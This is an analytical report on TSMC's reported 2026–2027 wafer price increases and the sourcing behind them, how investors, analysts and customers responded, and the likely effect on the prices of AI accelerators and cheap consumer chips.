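When a supplier sells a scarce part for less than buyers would pay, whoever gets the part keeps the difference. Suppose TSMC can make processors for 100 accelerators and cloud companies would buy 140 at the current price. The price of an accelerator then depends on what the keenest buyers will pay for those 100, say $30,000 each. If TSMC charges the designer $600 for each processor when it could have charged $900, there are still only 100 accelerators and they still sell for $30,000, so the designer keeps the extra $300 on each one.

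The designer may pass the saving on to the cloud companies, perhaps because it wants loyal customers for the same reasons as TSMC. The cloud companies' own customers gain only if the cloud companies pass it on too. A company such as Google, which designs accelerators for its own data centres, gets much of the benefit directly. Wei's pledge doesn't oblige companies further along the chain to hold back on prices, and there were few signs that they were doing so. Fontanelli told TSMC's managers in April that other parts of the AI supply chain were starting to earn "super normal returns". Intel, which is both a customer and a competitor of TSMC, raised the prices of its PC and server processors and cited market demand, according to Tom's Hardware.

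When chips are not scarce and several designers sell similar parts, competition keeps prices close to costs, so changes in wafer prices eventually reach the buyer. The Taiwanese designers who received notices in November were trying to agree new prices with their own customers before April to avoid absorbing the increase. TSMC's restraint is therefore likely to benefit buyers of ordinary chips sooner than buyers of AI accelerators.

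Holding prices down also means that TSMC has to use something other than price to decide who gets wafers. TSMC said in April that it did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among its customers. The Chinese report on credit limits also says that TSMC now considers a customer's finances and the progress of its data centres when it allocates capacity. If that is accurate, the system favours large, rich companies over the start-ups that moderate prices might otherwise help. It also gives TSMC influence over its customers, since a company that depends on next year's allocation has good reason to stay on friendly terms. TSMC has not named that influence as a benefit of its pricing policy, but it would lose much of the influence if it sold wafers to the highest bidder.

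## Did TSMC's prices stay stable?

TSMC was already charging more for its newest nodes when Wei spoke in June 2026, and by December reports pointed to another increase in January 2027. The size of these increases is hard to establish because TSMC has never confirmed a percentage, and its executives have said only that prices are going up. The reported percentages come from research firms, banks and unnamed people in the industry.

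| News published | Price change | Start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3–5% on "sub-5nm" nodes | 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| December 2025 | 3–10% on "sub-3nm" nodes, then yearly increases to 2029 | 1 January 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| January 2026 | Past increases only just covered inflation | Earlier years | Confirmed by TSMC, no figure |
| March 2026 | Increase on all nodes at 5/4nm and newer | 2026 | Research firm |
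| 27 May 2026 | Up to 15% on 3nm, then another 5–10% | Second half of 2026, then 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| 4 June 2026 | TSMC wants to raise prices and is working on it | Not given | Confirmed by TSMC, no figure |
| 8 June 2026 | Second-half increase postponed | First quarter of 2027 | Research firm |
| 23 June 2026 | 5–10% on 7nm and newer | Partly under way | Unnamed sources |
| 13 July 2026 | Single digits on mature nodes | January 2027 | Unnamed sources |
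| 21 July 2026 | 5–10% on advanced nodes, up to 10% on mature nodes, a further 10–15% on some HPC orders | Start of 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | 5–10% or 8–10% on the newest nodes | 2027 | Forecasts by two banks |
| September 2026 | 3–6%, highest on 2nm and 3nm | January 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| November 2026 | 10% to more than 20%, several foundries together | First quarter of 2027 | Unnamed sources |
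| November 2026 | 5–20%, foundries in general | 2027 | Research firm's forecast |

### The increase already in place

In September 2025, TSMC began telling customers that they would pay 3–5% more for sub-5nm chips in 2026, according to Taiwanese press reports summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025). By late December, the reported increase for sub-3nm chips was 3–10%, according to a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News relayed by TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Sub-3nm Prices 3-10% in 2026* (2025). Both ranges could be right, because each customer negotiates separately and the higher range covered fewer, newer nodes.

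The best evidence that the January increase took effect comes from analysts at TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm. In March they wrote, as their own observation, that TSMC had raised its 2026 prices on all nodes at 5/4nm and newer, and that TrendForce expected those lines to stay full to the end of the year. The 3–10% figure came through TrendForce's news desk, which works independently of the analysts and summarizes what other outlets have published. Readers often mistake these summaries for the firm's research.

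Prices on mature nodes seem to have been stable. TSMC had not raised them for more than three years, according to 赵's Wallstreetcn article *报道：台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价、预计涨幅为个位数百分比*. The same article, citing TrendForce data, reports that foundry prices in general rose by an average of 5–15% in the first half of 2026. In July, TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* described TSMC as having kept its prices "relatively steady until now". That description is fair for mature nodes, but prices on the newest nodes were steady only compared with memory prices.

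According to the December report, TSMC had told customers to expect a price increase on advanced nodes every year until 2029. If so, customers knew a year in advance that prices would rise in 2027, and an ordinary increase that January could not count as sudden. Even so, four yearly increases of 5% would raise the price of a wafer by 22%, and four of 10% would raise it by 46%.

### The 15% increase on 3nm

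Eight days before the shareholders' meeting, a Taiwanese newspaper, Commercial Times, reported that TSMC would raise 3nm prices again in the second half of 2026, by up to 15%, and might add 5–10% in 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) repeated the report in English. The Next Web then attributed it to TrendForce, which made a claim from a newspaper's unnamed sources look like a research firm's finding.

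TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin*, dated 8 June 2026, reported that TSMC had deferred the second-half increase to the first quarter of 2027, when prices would therefore rise more sharply than expected.

Four days later TechNode (2026), an English-language site covering Chinese technology, still described the 15% increase as planned. Its article relays a Chinese outlet's report and repeats both the 15% figure and the Commercial Times estimate of 3nm capacity, 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. The article probably retells the May story, so it is weak evidence that TSMC still planned the increase.

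The 23 June report in Culpium is harder to dismiss. Tim Culpan, who writes the newsletter, had spoken to several sources over some months. They told him that TSMC had already started raising prices and had instructed its remaining customers to include the increases in their purchase orders. He put the increases at 5–10% for 7nm and all more advanced processes, which was a smaller rise across more processes than Commercial Times had reported.

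Part of the conflict may come from how TSMC dates its prices. DIGITIMES reported in September that the January increase applied to the "wafer out" price, according to a summary on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *台积电被曝2027年1月起调涨晶圆代工价格约3%至6%，先进制程涨幅较高* (2026). "Wafer out" normally means the point at which a finished wafer leaves the production line, and an advanced wafer spends months on that line. A customer that ordered in autumn 2026 for delivery in January would therefore have had the new price on its purchase order well before the new year, and could reasonably have said that the increase had begun. Some conflict remains, because Culpan expected the increases to lift TSMC's revenue in the second half of 2026.

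A general 15% increase on 3nm wafers probably did not take effect in 2026. TrendForce's analysts and the sources who spoke to Nikkei in July described increases that would start in 2027, and Culpan's sources had given smaller figures. Some customers may well have paid 5–10% more from the summer. TSMC has published nothing that confirms or rules out a 2026 increase.

TSMC also does not seem to have carried the whole postponed increase into 2027. A 15% rise followed by another 5–10% would make a 3nm wafer 21% to 26.5% more expensive, and all the reported figures for TSMC's basic January increase are well below that. Either TSMC gave up part of the increase, which would be the clearest sign that its talk of restraint affected what customers paid, or the 15% was never a firm plan.

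### The terms for 2027

Nikkei published the fullest account of the new prices on 21 July, and Kalia and Shah summarised it for Reuters the same day. Nikkei reported that TSMC would raise its base prices by 5% to 10% from the start of 2027, depending on the customer and the product. Prices for mature nodes, including 12nm, 16nm and 28nm, would rise by up to 10%. Negotiations had begun in June and ended in July, so TSMC was already negotiating or about to start when Wei answered the shareholder.

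The 10–15% premium on extra HPC capacity comes on top of these base increases. It applies only to the part of an order that exceeds the customer's original commitment. HPC is TSMC's largest business, with 66% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026).

People familiar with TSMC's pricing told Nikkei that it had chosen the milder option of waiting until 2027 to raise prices, to give customers some time to adjust after the talks. *台積電明年擬漲芯片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026), a summary by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, includes this explanation. It also mentions TSMC's warning earlier in the year that the US-Iran conflict would disrupt supplies of important gases and raise its costs.

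Nikkei's sources attributed the increase to the cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories. TSMC's margin was high enough to absorb these costs for a year, so Sohail (2026) overstated their effect by writing in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* that they had forced the increase.

Dozens of outlets carried the story, but most were repeating Nikkei, so it looked better confirmed than it was. Evertiq's *Reuters* (2026), an article on a Swedish trade site, attributes the news to two people who spoke to Reuters about the negotiations. But the Reuters story it links to has Nikkei's name in its web address, and the 21 July version credits Nikkei for everything except TSMC's reply. Reuters may have added its own reporting later, but it is equally possible that Evertiq misread the attribution, so its article should not count as a second confirmation.

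The part about mature nodes has more independent support. A week before Nikkei's story, Economic Daily News reported that several chip designers had received notice of a January price increase. According to Zhao's account of that report, the increase would be in single digits, and TSMC would set the final prices in the fourth quarter.

The main evidence against Nikkei's figures is the September report, in which DIGITIMES' sources gave an increase of only 3–6%, with 2nm and 3nm at the higher end and mature nodes negotiated case by case. The summary on 金融界 carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, so its details need some caution. DIGITIMES' range overlaps with Nikkei's only at 5–6%. DIGITIMES may have been describing what typical customers had agreed to pay while Nikkei described the full spread, or one of them may have had poor sources. Nomura's forecast of 5–10% and J.P.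 Morgan's of 8–10% for advanced nodes favour Nikkei, but they can't settle the question because the bankers read the same newspapers and talk to the same suppliers as everyone else.

TSMC neither confirmed nor denied any of this. Its spokesperson told Reuters that it does not comment on pricing, and repeated Huang's phrase from January, "strategic, not opportunistic". Sohail's headline presents the phrase as TSMC's description of its decision to raise prices, which wrongly implies that TSMC had acknowledged such a decision. TaiwanPlus' headline, *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes*, is more accurate. TSMC had emailed the same standard line to Culpium in June, and Culpan took it as a tacit admission. He may have been right, but the reply is weak evidence because TSMC gives the same answer to every question about prices.

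### Where "up to 25%" comes from

On the day of Nikkei's report, Tom's Hardware reported price increases of "up to 25%", while most other outlets wrote "up to 10%". Both figures were based on the same pricing terms, but the higher one adds the largest premium to the largest base increase.

A wafer that costs 100 in 2026 would cost 105 to 110 in 2027 under the base increase alone. If it belongs to an HPC order above the customer's original commitment, the premium also applies. Adding the percentages gives 115 to 125. But if TSMC charges the premium on the new price, as a surcharge normally works, the two increases compound, and the most expensive wafer would cost 110 × 1.15 = 126.5.

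| A wafer at 100 in 2026 | Lowest 2027 price | Highest 2027 price |
|---|---|---|
| Base increase only | 105 | 110 |
| With premium, percentages added | 115 | 125 |
| With premium, percentages compounded | 115.5 | 126.5 |

Nikkei's report, as other outlets relayed it, does not specify which method TSMC uses. The difference is at most 1.5 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the base increase.

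Few customers would see their average price rise by 25%. If wafers previously cost 100 each, a customer that committed to 100 wafers and later asked for 20 more would, at the top rates, pay 110 for each of the first 100 and 126.5 for each of the other 20. That averages 112.75 per wafer, an increase of just under 13%. To pay 25% more on average, a customer would need to have committed to almost nothing in advance, which is unlikely for anyone buying AI chips from TSMC.

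The example also leaves out the January 2026 increase. If both years' reported base increases are right, a wafer on one of the newest nodes that cost 100 at the end of 2025 would cost 108 to 121 in January 2027.

### Scarcity or cost?

The premium can be understood as a charge for scarcity. When a factory is already full, the main drawback of giving one customer more wafers is that another customer can't have them. The reported premium applies only to HPC chips, the category in greatest demand, and only to customers who want more than their agreed share. If TSMC were charging more simply because extra wafers cost more to make, it would have the same reason to charge a phone-chip designer who asked for more 3nm capacity.

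The other explanation is that producing more chips than planned really is expensive. TSMC has to convert older lines, buy machines at short notice or use its American factory. Suppliers estimate that a factory costs four to five times as much to build in the United States as in Taiwan, according to 金融界's summary. Even before the 2026 increases, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* argued that raising prices across the portfolio made sense because of such spending. It put the extra earnings at $9 billion, which would not pay for one new factory that can make 2nm chips.

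At TSMC's gross margin of 67.7%, a wafer that sells for 100 costs about 32 to make. The premium adds between 10.5 and 16.5 to the price, so TSMC would only break even on it if the additional wafers cost roughly a third to a half more to make than ordinary ones. That is possible in Arizona, though wafers made there reportedly carry higher prices already. It is much less likely for additional wafers from existing lines in Taiwan, where fuller factories had been lowering the cost per wafer. The margin is an average across all of TSMC's products, so the threshold for HPC wafers could differ, but scarcity seems to account for most of the premium.

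The premium for late orders also has a more ordinary commercial motive. Suppliers in many industries charge more for late orders than for volumes agreed in advance, because early commitments help them plan. The premium gives an AI chip designer a reason to commit to a larger volume early, which shifts more of the risk of falling demand onto the designer.

### Which of the November figures are TSMC's

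The highest figures, 10% to more than 20%, come from the November notices to Taiwanese chip designers. TechSpot attributed the notices to TSMC and other contract manufacturers but gave no separate figure for TSMC. In the same article, TrendForce forecast increases of 5–20% for foundries generally. TrendForce expected the steepest increases on 8-inch wafers, the smaller discs used for many older chips, whereas TSMC makes its AI processors on 12-inch wafers.

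Other foundries had been raising prices faster for months. TrendForce reported in June that UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes mature chips, planned a broad increase for the first quarter of 2027, with notably larger targets than before. Vanguard, which runs 8-inch lines, had two increases taking effect in the third quarter of 2026, and PSMC was about to raise prices for all its customers a second time. By September there was talk that PSMC had raised its quotes by 40%, 金融界 reported. Increases of more than 20% therefore most likely came from companies like these. The reports that name TSMC put its mature-node increase at 10% or less.

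But they date from before TSMC was due to set its final prices. It could have settled on higher prices than it indicated in July, and the November notices do not rule this out. For a designer who has received a notice, it is a better guide than any published range.

TSMC is also partly responsible for what its rivals charge. It has been moving capacity from mature nodes to advanced ones, and TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) reports that Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research said this had tightened the supply of mature chips. TrendForce (2026) had already reported in May that the displaced orders were reaching UMC, and expected the full effect only after the second half of 2027. In June, TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) predicted that demand for AI components and cuts in foundry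 output would keep mature-node prices rising through 2027. A designer could therefore face a steep price increase because of TSMC's decisions even if TSMC's own increase were small.

### The pledge against the record

The 2027 prices had not taken effect as of 6 December 2026, so any judgment of them is provisional. Wei's remarks can be read in three ways, and the evidence that prices stayed stable is much stronger under some readings than others.

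| Reading of the pledge | Up to 6 December 2026 | If the reported 2027 terms take effect |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No increase at all | Uncertain: Culpium reported that some increases had begun | Broken |
| (b) No sudden or several-fold increase | Kept, as far as the reports show | Kept, unless the final prices are far above those indicated in July |
| (c) No use of the shortage to raise prices | Doubtful | Unclear for the base increase, probably broken by the premium |

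TSMC is due to raise prices within weeks, in January 2027, which would prove wrong anyone who took the pledge to mean no increases at all. The January 2026 increase is not evidence against that reading, because it came before the pledge.

The promise not to raise prices suddenly or several-fold has held up well. The most expensive wafer in the example rises by 26.5%, while a fourfold increase would take it to 400. Customers who finished negotiating in July also had more than five months' notice. The weak point is timing, since Culpan reported that the increase on 7nm, a relatively old node, caught some customers by surprise. A designer who first learned in November of a large increase from TSMC would have had only about six weeks to prepare.

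TSMC was probably using the shortage to charge more. Culpan's sources said that senior managers had seen memory makers benefit from higher prices, and had been telling sales staff since early 2026 to find ways to charge more and to justify the increases by TSMC's technical strengths. If that account is accurate, TSMC first decided that it could charge more and then looked for reasons, and rising costs were at most part of the explanation it gave customers.

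## How investors, analysts and customers reacted

TSMC's shares fell in Taipei on the day of the shareholders' meeting and rose in New York a few hours later, but neither move is good evidence of what investors thought of the pledge. Analysts' price forecasts and customers' own price increases are more useful evidence of the reaction to it.

### The share price in June

TSMC's shares fell NT$40, or 1.65%, to close at NT$2,385 in Taipei on 4 June (Tseng, 2026, *Taiwan Stocks Plunge 781 Points as Heavyweights Fall; TAIEX Closes at 45,677.46*). The Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, fell 1.7% after reaching a record the day before. Chotimah (2026), in *TAIEX Pulls Back from Record Peak, Ends 1.7% Lower*, attributed the index's fall to profit-taking and the conflict in the Middle East.

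TSMC makes up more than 40% of that index, so the two would normally move together, but the rest of the market also fell by about 1.7%. Around noon TSMC was down only 0.8%, while the other stocks had already lost about as much as they would by the close. This timing suggests that something in the meeting may have disappointed investors, but the late selling only brought TSMC's loss in line with the rest of the market's, and Wei had talked about much besides prices.

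TSMC's US-listed shares fell about 2% before trading opened that day, the Miami Herald article reported. They closed 1.88% higher, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end down after a wild swing* (2026), although the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip stocks, fell 2.15% and Micron fell 7.74%.

Share price moves that day don't establish that investors preferred TSMC's pricing policy to Micron's. Judging by the figures in *US AI chip stocks plunge, wiping out over $1.3 trillion* (Kim, 2026), Broadcom lost about 13%, which pulled the index down for reasons unrelated to TSMC's prices. Wei had also warned that chip supply would trail AI demand for years, which is good news for TSMC's shareholders.

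The rise in TSMC's shares suggests that few investors thought Wei had ruled out all price increases. At a gross margin of about two-thirds, a 5% price increase raises gross profit by 7.5% if costs stay the same. In May, Commercial Times reported that 3nm prices might rise and that this could support TSMC's margins, according to TrendForce (2026). If investors had expected such an increase and then heard Wei rule it out, they would have had reason to value the shares several percent lower. Buying prompted by the demand outlook could have offset that fall, so the evidence is only suggestive.

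Much bigger news then moved TSMC's shares. On Friday 5 June the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 10.3%, its worst day since March 2020. Kim attributed the fall to doubts about Broadcom's AI business and to a US jobs report that revived fears of higher interest rates. When the Taipei market reopened on Monday, TSMC fell NT$135, or 5.7%, to NT$2,230. This was its largest intraday fall ever, measured in Taiwan dollars (Chiang, Chang and Low, 2026, *Taiex plunges more than 2,600 points; TSMC suffers record intraday drop*).

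On 10 June TSMC closed at NT$2,255, Focus Taiwan reported, 7% below its price on the eve of the meeting. By 2 July it had recovered to NT$2,465, according to Taiwan News, almost 2% above the pre-meeting price. The share price can therefore be used to argue that the market liked or disliked the pledge, depending on the date chosen.

### Analysts expected increases anyway

After the pledge, the broker Susquehanna raised its price target for TSMC's US-listed shares to $575 on 22 June, and Bank of America raised its target to $590 two days later, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. The article does not give their reasons, so the higher targets show only that the pledge did not deter these brokers.

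Forecasts of TSMC's 2027 prices are better evidence of how analysts understood Wei. 赵 reported Nomura's forecast on 13 July. TrendForce's *TSMC After Earnings Call* (2026) collected two more the day after the July results call, and Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings* (2026) added another after the same results. On 22 July, the day after Nikkei reported on the 2027 terms, a TrendForce summary of a Barron's article included J.P. Morgan's forecast.

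| Firm | Forecast for 2027 | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nomura | 5–10% on 2nm, 3nm and 5nm, possibly more and on more nodes | None |
| Morgan Stanley | Another 5–10% on leading-edge wafers | Strong demand and the value of TSMC's services |
| Goldman Sachs | Low to mid single digits | None |
| Morningstar | Increases, no figure | Raw-material costs and tight supply |
| J.P. Morgan | 8–10% on advanced nodes | Protecting margins from the cost of overseas factories |

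None of the five expected prices to stay the same. Nomura, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs made their forecasts before Nikkei published the terms, although the press had been reporting increases since May. Goldman's forecast was the lowest and the closest to the 3–6% increase that DIGITIMES reported in September. Based on TSMC's second-quarter sales of advanced wafers, a 10% increase would bring in about $2 billion more a quarter than a 3% increase.

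Morgan Stanley and Morningstar both expected TSMC to raise prices at least partly because of strong demand or tight supply, although TSMC said in July that it did not base its prices on short-term market conditions. J.P. Morgan's explanation is closer to TSMC's own, which is that its margin has to fund expansion.

Few analysts publicly debated whether TSMC was wise to hold back on prices. J.P. Morgan's Gokul Hariharan came closest to saying the company was giving up profit when he suggested to Wei in July that a leading-edge foundry should earn more than a memory maker. His bank's forecast has the highest starting point of the five, so the bank evidently expected TSMC to collect some of that profit. Barchart's *Taiwan Semi Is Raising Wafer Manufacturing Prices* described the 2027 increases as good for shareholders, but it mostly retold Nikkei's story.

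Share prices partly supported the critics of restraint. By early June, Micron's shares had risen more than 200% in 2026 and TSMC's about 40%, according to the Miami Herald article. The article took no side, and said that which approach won would depend on the orders each company booked in the following months. Micron's shares then fell about 20% in two days, while TSMC's shares in Taipei were down 8% from their pre-meeting price on the morning of 8 June. One would expect TSMC's shares to fall less if investors thought its profits would last longer, but Micron's also had much further to fall after their larger rise.

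Morningstar raised its fair value estimate for TSMC's US-listed shares to $534, mainly because it expected the large cloud companies to keep spending heavily on data centres. Chip prices mattered less to the valuation. An analyst who expects TSMC to sell far more wafers has little reason to worry if it charges a few percent less for each.

### What the largest customers have said

No reply to the pledge from Nvidia, AMD, Apple or any other large customer has surfaced in the coverage of it, though one of them may have commented somewhere less visible. Three earlier remarks by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, show his attitude to TSMC's prices and capacity:

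- **June 2024:** Huang said that TSMC's shares were undervalued and backed Wei on the pricing of wafers and CoWoS packaging, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Supports C.C. Wei’s Theory* (2024).
- **May 2025:** A reporter at the Computex trade show in Taipei asked him about paying extra for chips made in the United States. "It doesn't matter," he replied, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s US Arizona Plant Could Hike Chip Prices* (2025). Industry sources expected a mark-up of about 30% on 4nm chips from Arizona.
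- **Early 2026:** He said that Nvidia's demand alone could force TSMC to more than double its capacity within a decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang warns TSMC needs to 'work very hard'*.

In these remarks Huang was relaxed about price and pressed TSMC for volume. That makes sense because Nvidia's wafers cost so little compared with the accelerators it sells. He also had reason to be polite, since a customer that depends on its supplier for scarce capacity gains little by complaining in public, and according to the 2024 report, Nvidia and TSMC were expected to negotiate the following year's prices.

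In mid-June 2026, Apple's Tim Cook told the Wall Street Journal, "Unfortunately, price increases are unavoidable." Culpium quoted him at the end of its report on TSMC's increases. Cook seems to have been talking about what Apple charges, and memory prices had risen far more than wafer prices. The quotation doesn't mention TSMC, though its timing makes it easy to mistake for a reply to the company's pledge.

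TSMC's customers AMD and Intel had both raised their own prices in 2026 because of rising costs, TaiwanPlus reported in July. Before the June meeting, the server maker Dell had said that large AI customers were signing multi-year deals without knowing the final price, because they cared more about getting computing power, according to an article on Webull. If the final buyers will sign without knowing the final price, chip designers should have little trouble passing on a 10% increase in wafer costs.

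Analysts cited in TrendForce's summary estimate that Nvidia will account for about $33 billion of TSMC's revenue in 2026, or 22% of the total, and overtake Apple as its largest customer. If Nvidia bought the same amount again, a 5–10% price increase would add between $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion to its bill.

MyDrivers, a Chinese site cited in the same summary, estimated that Apple's next flagship phone processor could cost $10 to $20 more to manufacture. That figure includes the move to the more expensive 2nm node, so only part of it comes from TSMC's price increase. MyDrivers also suggested that Apple might have to pay the premium on extra HPC orders, which is doubtful because TSMC counts smartphone chips separately from HPC.

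### More room for rivals to charge

Intel could benefit from higher TSMC prices both in selling its own processors and in its effort to manufacture chips for other companies. Li's July report discussed Intel's room to raise prices. In processors, AMD has to pay TSMC more, so Intel can charge more without becoming less competitive. But Intel had already raised its prices by then, so TSMC's 2027 increases could at most help it raise them further.

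J.P. Morgan did not expect Intel's foundry business to benefit much, because TSMC was likely to keep its technical lead with its next nodes, A16 and A14. A 10% price difference would also be a weak reason for a customer to spend years moving a design to another manufacturer.

赵 reported that TSMC's first price increase on mature nodes in more than three years would make it easier for UMC, PSMC and Vanguard to justify further increases of their own. But the industry was already preparing a third round of increases, to run from the second half of 2026 into 2027, so TSMC was following its smaller rivals on mature nodes.

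Shares in UMC, one of the smaller foundries, had already risen 5.2% in Taipei on 5 June, while the market as a whole fell. Focus Taiwan attributed the rise to a shortage of chips made with older processes.

### Small designers respond to the November notices

The clearest complaints came from Taiwan's smaller chip designers after the November notices, but several foundries had sent them, so the complaints were only partly a reaction to TSMC. TechSpot reported a loss of four to five percentage points of gross margin for designers who could not pass the cost on, which shows how much of their revenue goes to foundries.

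A 10% increase in foundry prices would reduce a chip designer's margin by 4 to 5 percentage points only if foundry charges took 40% to 50% of its revenue. With a 20% increase, the share would have to be 20% to 25%. A $600 processor accounts for 2% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, so a 10% increase in the processor's price would reduce the designer's margin by 0.2 percentage points.

Designers who were prepared to drop products planned to use the freed wafers for more valuable parts, such as chips designed for a single customer and specialised power-management chips. A designer's wafer allocation is worth more when capacity is short, so it makes sense to stop using it for the cheapest products. Buyers of those products could therefore see a part discontinued rather than raised in price.

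Moving to a Chinese foundry offered little relief. Hua Hong and Nexchip were running close to full, with some of their 8-inch capacity fully booked, and Nexchip's customers had already accepted higher prices for the first half of 2027.

Designers of custom AI and server chips were in a much better position. GUC and Alchip, two Taiwanese companies that design such chips for larger firms, had full project pipelines. Investors expected GUC to earn more from Google, Microsoft and Tesla processors in 2027, and Alchip expected about $1 billion that year from one new American project. Makers of low-priced chips were also watching packaging and testing prices, which had not risen again by November but could be the next to go up.

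## What a buyer of AI chips should plan for

If TSMC raised its wafer prices by 10% and chip designers passed on only the extra cost, a typical AI accelerator would cost about 0.3% more, while a cheap consumer chip could cost 4% more. The 2027 increases would therefore add little to an AI chip buyer's budget. Getting the chips on time is a bigger problem, and TSMC decides who gets them mostly by means other than price.

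### From a wafer price to a chip price

A buyer can estimate the effect of a TSMC price increase with one multiplication:

*Percentage change in the chip's price = TSMC's share of that price × TSMC's percentage increase*

The formula assumes that the designer keeps its profit per chip unchanged in dollars. TSMC's share is hard to find because designers do not publish it. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the costs of the B200, an accelerator with two large pieces of silicon, called dies, and 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The first four figures below come from that estimate, and the fifth is the remainder of the total.

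| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Processor dies, made by TSMC | $900 |
| Packaging, done by TSMC | $1,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | About $1,000 |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | About $500 |

Epoch AI assumed that a wafer costs $17,000 on 4NP, the TSMC process Nvidia uses for the B200, and that 40% to 70% of the dies work. About 60 of these dies fit on a wafer, so if 60% work, each working die costs a little under $500. Some of the other figures are much less certain, such as the cost of lost parts, which could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700. The estimate covers only the accelerator module, not the server around it or Nvidia's spending on research and software.

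Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, the dies account for 2.6% of the price, so a 10% increase in wafer prices adds 0.26%, or $90. If TSMC also charged 10% more for packaging, the buyer would pay $200 more, or 0.6%. The reported 2027 terms allow increases of up to 26.5%, on late HPC orders, which would add about $240 for the dies.

Designers may instead keep their gross margin at a fixed percentage, which means raising the price by several dollars for every dollar of extra cost. The formula should then use TSMC's share of the designer's cost instead of its share of the price. The dies make up 14% of the B200's $6,400 cost, so a 10% increase in wafer prices would raise the chip's price by 1.4%, or about $490. In a shortage, a designer may simply charge whatever buyers will pay, in which case a higher wafer price might not change the chip's price at all.

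A cloud company that designs its own accelerators pays closer to cost for them, so a TSMC price increase is a larger percentage of what it pays. Epoch AI estimated that processor dies made up 13% of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the fourth quarter of 2025, and packaging made up 15%. A 10% increase on both would raise component costs by 2.8%. The cloud company would still pay fewer extra dollars per chip than an Nvidia customer would if Nvidia kept its percentage margin.

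Cheap chips are far more exposed to foundry price increases. In an invented example, a designer sells a chip for a household gadget for $2, pays the foundry 80 cents and has 20 cents of other costs. A 10% foundry increase adds 8 cents, or 4% of the chip's price. If the designer cannot pass it on, its gross margin falls from 50% to 46%, which matches the loss of four to five percentage points that TechSpot reported for Taiwanese designers. A shopper buying the gadget for $40 would hardly notice an extra 8 cents. After Huang spoke to the BBC in June, TechNews 科技新報's *台積電財務長接受 BBC 專訪* (2026) warned that higher TSMC prices could eventually reach consumer electronics. That is possible, but the designer is at greater risk than the shopper.

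TechSpot expected the higher foundry costs from January 2027 to show up in shipments around March or April. Buyers of accelerators may see the effect even later, because the chips have to be packaged, tested and installed in servers after the wafers are finished.

### Memory and the designer's margin

Memory prices and Nvidia's margin can change the price of a B200 much more than TSMC can. Each case in the table below starts from a price of $35,000, with everything else held constant.

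| Change | Added to the price | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer price rises 10% | $90 | 0.3% |
| Memory price rises 10% | $290 | 0.8% |
| Nvidia raises its gross margin by one percentage point | About $2,000 | 5.8% |
| Wafer price rises to four times its old level | $2,700 | 7.7% |
| Memory price doubles | $2,900 | 8.3% |

Counting the dies and memory lost in failed packages would add about a quarter to the wafer and memory figures but would not change the order of the table.

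Wei said on the July results call that TSMC does not suddenly raise its prices by "4x or 5x", according to LSEG's transcript. A fourfold wafer price would have been ruinous for the designer of a $2 chip, but a B200 buyer would have paid less than 8% more. Wei's pledge therefore matters less to buyers of AI accelerators, who could have afforded the increase, than to designers whose chips sell for little more than they cost to make.

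Memory had already become the largest component cost before the steepest price increases of 2026. Its share of component spending in the four companies' AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of that growth. By the same estimates, a 10% increase in the price of every processor die in those chips would have cost the four companies about $700 million in 2025.

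Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of capital spending for the 2026 financial year to higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Meta raised its 2026 spending range by $10 billion, also citing component prices. A buyer forecasting accelerator prices should therefore watch memory contracts first, and then how much competition Nvidia faces.

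### Why delivery matters more than price

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a cloud company rents out an accelerator for $3 an hour and keeps it busy 70% of the time. The accelerator brings in about $50 a day. A two-day delay costs about $100 in revenue, slightly more than the $90 wafer increase, and a three-month delay costs about $4,600. The company saves some electricity while it waits, but far too little to change the comparison.

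The designer has even more to lose. On these estimates, Nvidia makes about $28,600 of gross profit on a B200, while the dies cost it $900. If dies were the only scarce part, Nvidia would profit from ordering another pair even with only about a 3% chance of selling the finished chip. Every designer of expensive accelerators has a similar incentive to ask for too many wafers. A higher wafer price would barely weaken that incentive, so TSMC needs other ways to judge who really needs them.

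Wei described two of these practices on the July results call. TSMC's checks on AI data centres cover "the building, the location, the demand, the racks", according to LSEG's transcript. TSMC also works with customers to divide wafers between central processors, graphics processors and custom accelerators, which all use the same leading-edge lines. This division affects buyers because a server needs both central processors and accelerators, so extra wafers for one are of little use without the other.

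박 reported that in October TSMC said it also considers cloud companies' capital spending, finances and power supply when it plans its total capacity. TSMC did not say that a customer with weak finances gets fewer wafers.

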